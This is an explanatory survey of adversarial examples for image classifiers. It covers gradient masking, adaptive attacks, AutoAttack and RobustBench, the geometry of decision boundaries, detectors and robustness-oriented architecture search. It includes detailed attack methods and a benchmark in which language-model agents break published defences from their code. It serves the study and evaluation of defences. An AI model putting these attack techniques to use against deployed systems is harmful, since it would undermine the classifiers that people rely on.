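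For randomised defences, the remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose one entry of the true average gradient is +1 and randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the correct sign only about 63% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the correct sign about 93% of the time, because averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of the number of draws. One of the ICLR defences, which randomly switched off units in each layer, was originally tested with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255.

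Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from a loop that "cleans" the image before classification. The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. BPDA can also work, and Athalye and colleagues used it to break PixelDefend. Their attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits.

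Some defences only make attacks slower. Athalye and colleagues do not count this as robustness, because an attack that takes ten seconds per image instead of one still finds adversarial examples just as close to the original images.

### Masking that nobody intended

Masking can also occur in a network that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Standard attacks on some of them appeared to fail because computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which has limited precision.

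The last step of a classifier usually turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For one ballot image, the scores were 49.2 for the correct class and −48.6 for the other. The probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the software rounded to zero, and the probability of the correct class became exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here both are (1, 0), so this gradient is zero, and so is every gradient further back in the network.

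The effect on measured robustness was large. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked a 20-layer network with an improved version of PGD, its accuracy rose from 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. It was still 64.4% at 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the whole picture. When they changed the loss to the difference between the two raw scores, which does not involve the rounded probabilities, accuracy fell to zero at every budget they tried.

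A new architecture can change the size of a network's scores. The network might then look more robust only because the usual loss no longer gives an attack a gradient to follow.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews recent evidence that even TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also covers defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove perturbations. Their robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

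### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several results that should not occur if an attack is working properly. The last row of the table adds a related check on whether the attack has reached its full strength.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Black-box or transferred attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Transferred examples cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while its authors' white-box attack left 80%. |
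| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | A many-step attack should do at least as well. If it does worse, it is probably getting stuck. |
| Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget | The attacker could turn every image into one from another class. |
| A larger budget does not lower accuracy | Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Gradients should guide the search better than chance. In the rounding example, a random point within the budget changes the label about half the time. |
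| Results change with more steps, restarts or random draws | The attack had not finished. Croce and colleagues restarted a random search 30 times instead of once and cut one network's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. |

A defence that shows none of these signs may still be weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a longer checklist but calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. It says that some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences do not.

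### Why adaptive evaluations failed

Researchers design an adaptive attack after a defence is complete, using what they know about how the defence works. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included one, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. These figures come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), who wanted to know whether the better tests had led to better defences.

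Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, and broke all thirteen. Almost all had been published with adaptive evaluations. Most added no robustness, since the attacks reduced their accuracy to that of a baseline network. The researchers reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick the thirteen because the attacks worked.

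Breaking these defences required no new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it. Others had left part of the defence out of the attack, or had attacked a complicated system as a whole when only one or two components mattered. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and most were close to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen loss.

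Choosing the loss is the hardest part. Some evaluations used a loss that an attack could maximise without succeeding. For example, if a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, an attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector. If the loss is the sum of their scores, an attack can reach a high total by making the classifier extremely confident in a wrong answer while the detector still rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues identify this problem in five of the thirteen cases. One alternative is to perturb the original image until the network's internal activations match those of a natural image from another class. A detector that accepts natural images will then tend to accept the perturbed one.

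In five cases the search method also mattered, because some losses are hard to differentiate and black-box methods handled them better than gradient methods did. Three of the defences included adversarial training that used an attack too weak for the defence, the same mistake made with thermometer encoding.

The results show that a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence for a defence, because its designers have to rule out every possible attack and a single successful one is enough to break it. The results do not prove that the thirteen underlying ideas are worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some version of them might work.

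### AutoAttack

If each defence needs its own attack, the results depend on the skill and patience of whoever runs the test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, created AutoAttack as a common minimum test. It runs four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if none of them makes the network misclassify it.

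The first attack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a bad choice can make a network look robust. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set points during its 100 steps, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss and whether it is still finding better points. If not, it may halve the step size and return to the best point so far.

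The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Logits are the raw class scores. This loss avoids the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy gives for very confident networks:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the network's answers and the DLR loss unchanged. The same rescaling reduces the probability that cross-entropy uses for the second class from about 2% to a number so small that the computer rounds it to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the image toward each of nine wrong classes in turn.

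The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it directly.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 non-random models from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. Using several attacks proved important. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89.5% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but zero under both the DLR and FAB attacks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

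AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, in which Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step and Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the average result over 20 runs. This version leaves out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. In nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy was always below the published figure, and by more than 10 points in seven.

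AutoAttack is only a minimum test, because its four attacks are always the same and cannot exploit the weaknesses peculiar to one design. The network in the last row of the warning-signs table is an example. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack, one of the four attacks, lowered it to 7.4%.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench is the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack. To keep its scores reliable, it accepts only models that meet three conditions:

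- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- The network gives the same output each time it sees the same image.
- Classification does not involve an optimisation loop.

These conditions exclude defences for which standard attacks often give inaccurate results. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the conditions when reliable tests for such defences exist. Developers must also describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers. The leaderboard can list a model temporarily without this, but marks its score as unverified.

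Anyone may submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score. AutoAttack flags possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what AutoAttack's own white-box attacks achieve.

The leaderboard's rules exclude designs that contain rounding, randomness or an internal search, however robust they are. These designs need an adaptive evaluation instead. The rules do not require a particular architecture, but in the early versions all the models available for download were variants of residual networks (ResNets). The leaderboard therefore provides more evidence about training methods than about unusual architectures.

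Robust accuracy is an average, so even when measured correctly it can hide very weak cases. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones likely to lie near a decision boundary, and then used adversarial training. Among the images whose wrong labels the network had learned, perturbations within a budget of 8/255 could restore the correct label for 91.1%, while ordinary targeted attacks succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. This shows that perturbations can easily undo some of what an adversarially trained network has learned. It does not break the defence, because the selected images were near a boundary from the start and their content still matched the correct class.

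### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) later automated part of the process in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that experts mostly combine known techniques, and wrote a program, A³, that searches through the combinations.

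A³ first searches for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It tries removing layers and applying BPDA at each possible place, with either the identity function or a small trained network as the substitute. Next it chooses an attack method, its settings and a loss. It tests many candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. After finding a good attack, it searches for another that works on the images where the first one failed, and it usually ends with a sequence of three. An adversarial image counts as a success only if it fools the original network as well as the simplified one.

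On ten of 24 defences, the attacks that A³ found left robust accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, where AutoAttack left accuracy at 77.6%, the designers' own best adaptive attack left it at 31.6%, and A³ left it at 26.9%. On the other 14, A³ was about as strong as AutoAttack and typically twice as fast.

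On five of the best adversarially trained models from RobustBench, A³ and AutoAttack never differed by more than 0.1 points. A³'s large gains over AutoAttack came on defences that added something new to the network, such as randomness, a detector or a step that masks gradients. An AutoAttack score is therefore much better evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained network of a familiar type than for a novel design.

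More computing time can also make an attack much more effective. For one adversarially trained network with an unusual activation function, A³ reduced accuracy to 63.6% under its normal time limit and to 17.7% when Yao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per image for each attack. They acknowledge that A³ can use only the techniques they give it, so people still have to invent new kinds of attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a simpler form of automation, in which a program chooses a combination of attacks to replace AutoAttack's fixed set of four.

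Language models can now do some of this work from a defence's source code. AutoAdvExBench (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how many defences a language-model agent can break without human help. The agent is a language model that can write code, run it and respond to the results.

| Attacker | Real-world defences broken | Exercise-like defences broken |
|---|---|---|
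| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

The preprint by Carlini and colleagues describes 24 exercise-like defences and 51 real-world ones. The exercise-like defences come from a Google course on evaluating robustness and implement ideas from published defences in short, clear code. The real-world defences use researchers' own code or other public implementations. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

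The preprint also reports where agents failed in the four stages of an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real-world code, got 31 of the 51 defences running in a standard form, made 22 of them differentiable, attacked 13 of those with FGSM and extended the attack to many steps for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

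A success in the benchmark is not always conclusive either, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned versions of the original defence. Still, the best result on real-world defences rose from 21% in the March 2025 preprint to 37% in the conference version that July. Language models have improved much since then, so current agents can probably break more. In the preprint, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so researchers can afford to test their own designs this way before publishing them.

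## What do decision boundaries look like, and does reshaping them help?

An adversarial example lies just across a decision boundary from the original image, so a network's robustness at an image is the distance to the nearest boundary. Researchers have measured this distance, and the shape of the boundary, around real images. Some have then trained networks to have differently shaped boundaries, or tried to recognise adversarial examples by the geometry around them. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi, Pascal Frossard and their collaborators did much of the early work.

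### Measuring the distance

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w · x + b and picks the class by the sign of the score. Its boundary is flat, so the shortest way across is perpendicular to it. The smallest perturbation r that reaches the boundary, and its length, are

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²  and  ‖r‖ = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

where ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean length. No such formula exists for the curved boundary of a neural network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore apply the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, their method treats the network as linear, with the score and gradient it has at the current point, and jumps to where that linear function would be zero. In the two-class case this is a form of Newton's method for finding the zeros of a function.

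Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, and the score a² + b² − 1, so its boundary is a circle of radius 1. An attack starts from a = 2, b = 0, where the true distance to the boundary is 1.

| Step | a | Score | Length of gradient | Next jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0000 | 3.0000 | 4.00 | 0.7500 |
| 1 | 1.2500 | 0.5625 | 2.50 | 0.2250 |
| 2 | 1.0250 | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 |
| 3 | 1.0003 | 0.0006 | | |

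The first jump falls short because the slope becomes gentler on the way. Later jumps approach the circle without crossing it, so DeepFool finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%. This increases its length from 0.9997 to 1.0197, which puts the point just inside the circle.

When there are more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest. Because it chooses the best step one at a time, it may miss a shorter route, so the distance it finds is only an upper bound on the true distance.

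For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length. FGSM's perturbation was 4.7%, about 25 times as large, at the smallest budget that fooled the classifier on 90% of the images. Part of this gap arises because FGSM is designed for the L-infinity norm and the comparison used Euclidean length. On a CIFAR-10 network, the slow search used by Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations almost the same size as DeepFool's (2.4% and 2.3%), but it took more than 50 seconds per image instead of about one.

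### Why random noise rarely reaches the boundary

Random noise fools networks far less often than adversarial perturbations do. In a linear classifier with d input dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the label, or about 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that the same rule holds for gently curved boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived similar results for several other kinds of noise.

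If an attacker can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions, the required length falls to about √(d/m) times the minimum. When m is 1% of d, this is about 10 times the minimum.

The proof covers curved boundaries only if they don't bend too sharply. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bend by the radius of the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, this radius must be at least 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. They could not measure such balls in real networks, but they tested the proof's prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, which suggests that real boundaries are close to flat in most directions. They also built a perturbation entirely from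 faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and a network labelled the altered image a pineapple.

Random noise is a poor test of robustness. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every image they could attack successfully, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several lengths, up to ten times the length of the adversarial perturbation. Most left the label unchanged, even when the image became hard for a person to recognise. Adding noise to the training images did little to reduce the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and it lowered their accuracy a lot.

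Sutton and colleagues explain this with a model in which two classes fill two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions. Suppose the centres are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap almost completely. If n is large, almost all of each ball's volume lies close to any given plane through its centre. A flat boundary halfway between the centres therefore classifies nearly every point correctly, and nearly every point is about 0.05 from it.

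When n = 196,608, the number of values in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, and points are spread evenly through the balls, the bounds that Sutton and colleagues proved imply that a well-chosen perturbation of length 0.06 changes the label of more than 99.99% of points. A perturbation picked at random from a ball of radius 2.5 has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of causing an error. Testing this classifier with random noise would therefore reveal no weakness, although its margin is extremely thin.

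### One perturbation for most images

An attacker can also compute a single perturbation that works on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) build one in *Universal adversarial perturbations* by going through a set of training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to fool the classifier on an image, they use DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would fool it, add this to the perturbation, and project the result back within the size limit.

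"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10/255, two and a half times the usual ImageNet budget today. These perturbations changed the predicted label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the network. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks.

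The decision boundaries near different images tend to face in related directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary. Most of these perturbations lie close to a subspace of few dimensions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions fooled 38% of new images, while a random vector of the same length from the whole space fooled 10%.

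In a follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) showed that a shared orientation does not fully account for perturbations this small. If the boundary were flat near every image, the theory would guarantee a universal perturbation whose size grows with the square root of the number of dimensions that the perpendiculars span. In deep networks, that number is too large to explain such small perturbations. The theory works better if the boundary bends towards many images along the same directions, because a step in one of those directions then reaches it sooner. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that enough shared curvature of this kind guarantees a small universal perturbation.

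In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of two small networks' decision boundaries at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundaries were almost flat in most directions. In the few curved directions, they bent away from the image more often than towards it. These directions were largely the same from image to image, so the ones computed from 100 training images also fitted images not used in training.

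The networks are also vulnerable along these shared directions. Fawzi and colleagues took the 200 most curved directions out of 3,072 and measured how much of different perturbations lies within the subspace they span. The part of an adversarial perturbation inside this subspace was 60% to 64% as long as the whole perturbation, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two natural images.

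They also studied whether each class occupies one region or many separate pockets. They could connect every pair of images that an ImageNet network gave the same label by a continuous path along which the label never changed. This held even when one image was an adversarial example or altered random noise. An image wrongly labelled "puma" therefore appears to lie in the same connected region as images of real pumas.

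Training a network on universal perturbations did little to protect it from new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on images altered by ten such perturbations, then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. A second round of training raised the figure to 80.0%, and further rounds never got it below 76.2%.

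### How adversarial training changes the boundary

Adversarial training with a fresh attack on every image works better and has a measurable effect on the boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions per image. The table gives the accuracy that remains when an attacker may move each image a given Euclidean distance along only the first or only the tenth direction.

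| Distance | Standard training, 1st direction | Standard training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

After standard training, every image has at least ten perpendicular directions in which a step of 0.5 is enough to change the label. The boundary is only slightly farther away in directions between these. Adversarial examples therefore fill large continuous areas close to each image, contrary to an early suggestion that they are isolated points. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in all the measured directions, but almost every image can still be attacked at a distance of 2.

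Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature of the boundary, using 50 of the images and ten directions for each. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture did. However, they mainly compared two residual networks, so the result may not extend to architectures that differ more.

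In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had earlier found the same flattening in the loss. They gave an 18-layer network standard training, then 20 more passes on adversarial examples. Before the extra passes, the network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 4/255 and 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. Afterwards it kept 61.0% and 56.9%. The gradient hardly changes across a nearly flat loss surface, so FGSM's one long step works almost as well as PGD's many short ones.

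Two other studies seem to contradict the finding that robust networks have flatter boundaries. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that, in an undefended digit classifier, 38 of 81 boundaries between pairs of classes could each be closely fitted by a single flat plane. After adversarial training, this linearity broke down. The Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*, a summary by two of the researchers involved, describes a method that releases randomly moving particles from an image and counts how many hit the boundary. More particles hit a jagged boundary than a smooth one at the same distance. By this measure, robust networks also have locally sharp boundaries.

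These results may all be correct, because they describe different things. A boundary can be flat near each image but face a different direction near the next, so no single plane fits it. Randomly moving particles sample a whole neighbourhood, while Paiton and colleagues computed curvature at individual points, in networks they had given smooth activation functions. "Flat" therefore means little in this literature without a stated scale.

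### Does flatness cause robustness?

For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, distance to the decision boundary is the definition of robustness rather than a cause of it, since a correctly classified image withstands a budget of ε exactly when the boundary is farther away than ε. Whether the boundary's flatness contributes to that distance is a separate question.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic function, and showed that the distance at which the label changes is at least

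(‖g‖ / ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1 )

Here g is the gradient of the loss, ν is its largest curvature in any direction, and c is how much the loss must rise before the label changes. If ‖g‖ and c are both 1, the bound is 1 on a flat surface, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.25 when ν is 24. The bound is exact if the gradient points along the most curved direction. In the network studied, the gradient roughly followed that direction after adversarial training, but less closely before.

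A flat boundary is not enough for robustness, because with no curvature the formula gives a distance of c / ‖g‖, which is tiny if the gradient is large. The linear digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked has a perfectly flat boundary, yet FGSM defeated it almost completely. Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity because, with a constant slope, the effects of small changes to thousands of inputs add up. This is consistent with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues favouring linearity, since a slope that gets steeper along the way brings the boundary closer still.

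To test whether low curvature itself makes a network robust, they added a penalty on curvature to standard training:

L_r = (1/h²) · E ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The penalty compares the gradient of the loss ℓ at an image x with the gradient a distance h away in direction z. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. Because only a few directions are strongly curved, z is chosen from directions known to have high curvature instead of being sampled at random. Apart from this term, training uses only ordinary images. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

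| Network and measure | Standard training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this robustness as on par with adversarial training, although it is 4 to 7 points lower. Most of it remained when Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, a stronger test, on the WideResNet with the curvature penalty. Its robust accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 44.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

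This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers reduced the curvature and robustness increased. Flatness is probably one cause of robustness, not just a side effect of adversarial training. But the penalty may also have made the gradients smaller or changed which features the network uses, either of which could move the boundary farther from the inputs. The remaining gap suggests that adversarial training does more than flatten the loss. Paiton and colleagues' newer measurements don't settle whether flatness causes robustness, because they compare trained networks and show only that curvature and vulnerability are correlated.

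### Redrawing the boundary in the last layer

A defence can also keep most of the network and change how its last layer divides up the classes. Wang found that a distance-based last layer is less sensitive to perturbations but separates the classes less well, and combined it with the usual weighted sums. The original last layer provisionally classifies each image in a batch. The defence then averages the features of the images assigned to each class, mixes this average with a stable one from the training data, and picks the class for each image whose mixed average is nearest to the image's features.

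Wang reports that this improves several of the best adversarially trained networks after brief further training of only the last layer. However, the provisional guess is an all-or-nothing choice, so a tiny change to the input can abruptly move the class averages, and the true gradient is of little use to an attacker. Wang acknowledges this masking and, along with running AutoAttack, attacks the defence through several substitute models with usable gradients, including the original last layer. This is a more careful test than AutoAttack alone, but it still depends on how well the substitutes imitate the defence, and an attack that exploits the jumps in the averages might find more errors.

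### Detecting adversarial examples by their surroundings

If the decision boundary curves differently around natural and adversarial images, a detector could reject the adversarial ones without any change to the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues proposed such a detector in 2017, based on their curvature measurements. On average, the boundary near a natural image bends away from that image, and so bends towards a slightly perturbed image on the other side. The detector estimates the average curvature from random directions and flags the input if it exceeds a threshold.

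The curvature-based detector was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet at the best threshold. It also correctly guessed the original label of 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet and 74% on VGG-19. But Fawzi and colleagues tested it only on DeepFool perturbations, which stop just past the boundary. When they made the same perturbations two or five times as long, detection got worse, because the curvature at the image no longer reflected the part of the boundary the image had crossed. An attacker working within the usual limits on perturbation size can easily go that far.

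Another geometric detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a given point. If doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, the local dimension is about two, and if eight times as many, about three. The detector computes this dimension from a network's internal activations, and it tends to be higher for adversarial examples than for natural images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the detector as one of nine ICLR 2018 defences and found that it missed adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even when the attack took no account of the detector. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

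This repeated a broader result from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors that relied on supposed differences between natural and adversarial images. They bypassed all ten, using new loss functions where necessary to fool the classifier and the detector together. The differences were real, but they were properties of the particular attacks that the detectors' designers had tried, and an attacker who knew about them could remove them.

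## Can an automated search find an architecture that resists attack?

In neural architecture search (NAS), a program rather than an engineer chooses a network's layers and connections. NAS has produced some of the most accurate image classifiers, and researchers have tried adding robustness as a second goal. Some search for a design that gains more from adversarial training, which has improved robust accuracy by a few points at best. Others search for a design that resists attack after standard training alone, and have found networks that withstand weak attacks but not strong ones.

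### How a search works

An automated search chooses from a set of possible designs called the search space. Most searches design one small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make the network. A cell is a graph whose nodes are feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass between layers, and whose edges are operations that turn one map into another. Typical operations are a 3×3 convolution, which computes each output value from a 3-by-3 patch of the input, average pooling, and a skip connection, which passes the map on unchanged. A "zero" operation removes the edge.

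In NAS-Bench-201, a widely used search space, each cell has six edges with five possible operations on each. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many compute the same function, and only 6,466 are distinct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, adversarially trained all the distinct ones, and each training run took about 1.8 hours on a graphics processor. Other search spaces contain hundreds of millions of designs, so a search must either try only a few or avoid training each one it tries.

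An evolutionary search trains a few designs, keeps the best, makes slightly altered copies and repeats. A copy might have an extra layer or a different connection.

A second method uses a supernet, one large network with every operation on every edge. Each design in the space is the supernet with some operations switched off, so researchers train the supernet once and reuse its parameters for every design. These parameters are not the best for any single design, but they only have to be good enough for researchers to rank the designs in roughly the right order.

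Differentiable search, best known from DARTS, gives each candidate operation on an edge a weight and adds up the weighted outputs. Gradient descent alternates between updating these weights and updating the network's parameters. If the convolution on an edge ends with a weight of 0.6, the skip connection with 0.3 and pooling with 0.1, the final cell keeps the convolution because it has the largest weight. Researchers then train the chosen design from scratch.

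### How robustness enters the score

Each of these methods needs a score to compare designs. Accuracy under attack is the most direct measure of robustness, but it takes extra computation and is only as reliable as the attack. Some evolutionary searches save time by reusing adversarial examples made in advance against another network. Valentim and colleagues consider this an inadequate substitute for attacking each candidate.

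Other scores measure how sensitive the network is to its input. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) describes a search called RACL that uses the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For example, if the correct class leads by 2 points and the lead can change by at most 10 points per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the label.

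Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, try two scores of this kind. The cheaper one uses the Jacobian, the table of gradients of every class score with respect to every input value. For a small perturbation δ with no entry larger than ε, the change in class score k is approximately

|fₖ(x + δ) − fₖ(x)| ≈ |Jₖ · δ| ≤ ε · Σⱼ|Jₖⱼ|

This is the same sum that gives the attacker's effect on a linear classifier, with gradient entries in place of weights. The search is biased toward designs for which this sum is small.

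The other score is a certified lower bound, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. To compute it, the method encloses each operation between two straight lines. If the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for example, the output is never above 0.75(x + 1) and never below 0. Combining these lines layer by layer gives limits on the final class scores. The search then chooses the architecture α that minimises

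L(α) − γ · R(α)

where L is the loss on held-out images, R is the robustness score and γ, set to 0.01, is the weight on robustness.

All these scores describe a network with particular parameters, and retraining the final network changes them. A certificate computed during the search therefore guarantees nothing about the finished network. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) also found a limit to the Jacobian score, after computing it for all 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 designs. The score ranked the designs well for FGSM and for small perturbation budgets, but not for larger budgets, where a straight-line approximation is less accurate.

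### RobNet

In *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2020), Guo, Yang and colleagues used a supernet to study which designs benefit most from adversarial training, and introduced a family of networks called RobNets. The cell they searched over has 14 edges, and each edge can carry a convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, which gives 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, possible cells.

For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, the researchers switched on a random part of the supernet, made adversarial examples against that part with seven steps of PGD, and trained the part on those examples. They then drew 1,000 designs at random and trained each for three more passes through the data, which raised robust accuracy considerably. Accuracy under PGD averaged 50.3%, and most designs were close to that, but a substantial number were far below it.

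To find out what distinguished the good designs, Guo and colleagues described each of the best 300 and the worst 300 with 28 zeros and ones, each showing whether a possible operation was present. A linear classifier separated the two groups with 98.7% accuracy. Nearly all its weights were positive, so adding almost any operation made a design more likely to be in the robust group. They concluded that networks are more robust when they are densely connected, meaning that they use a larger share of the possible connections.

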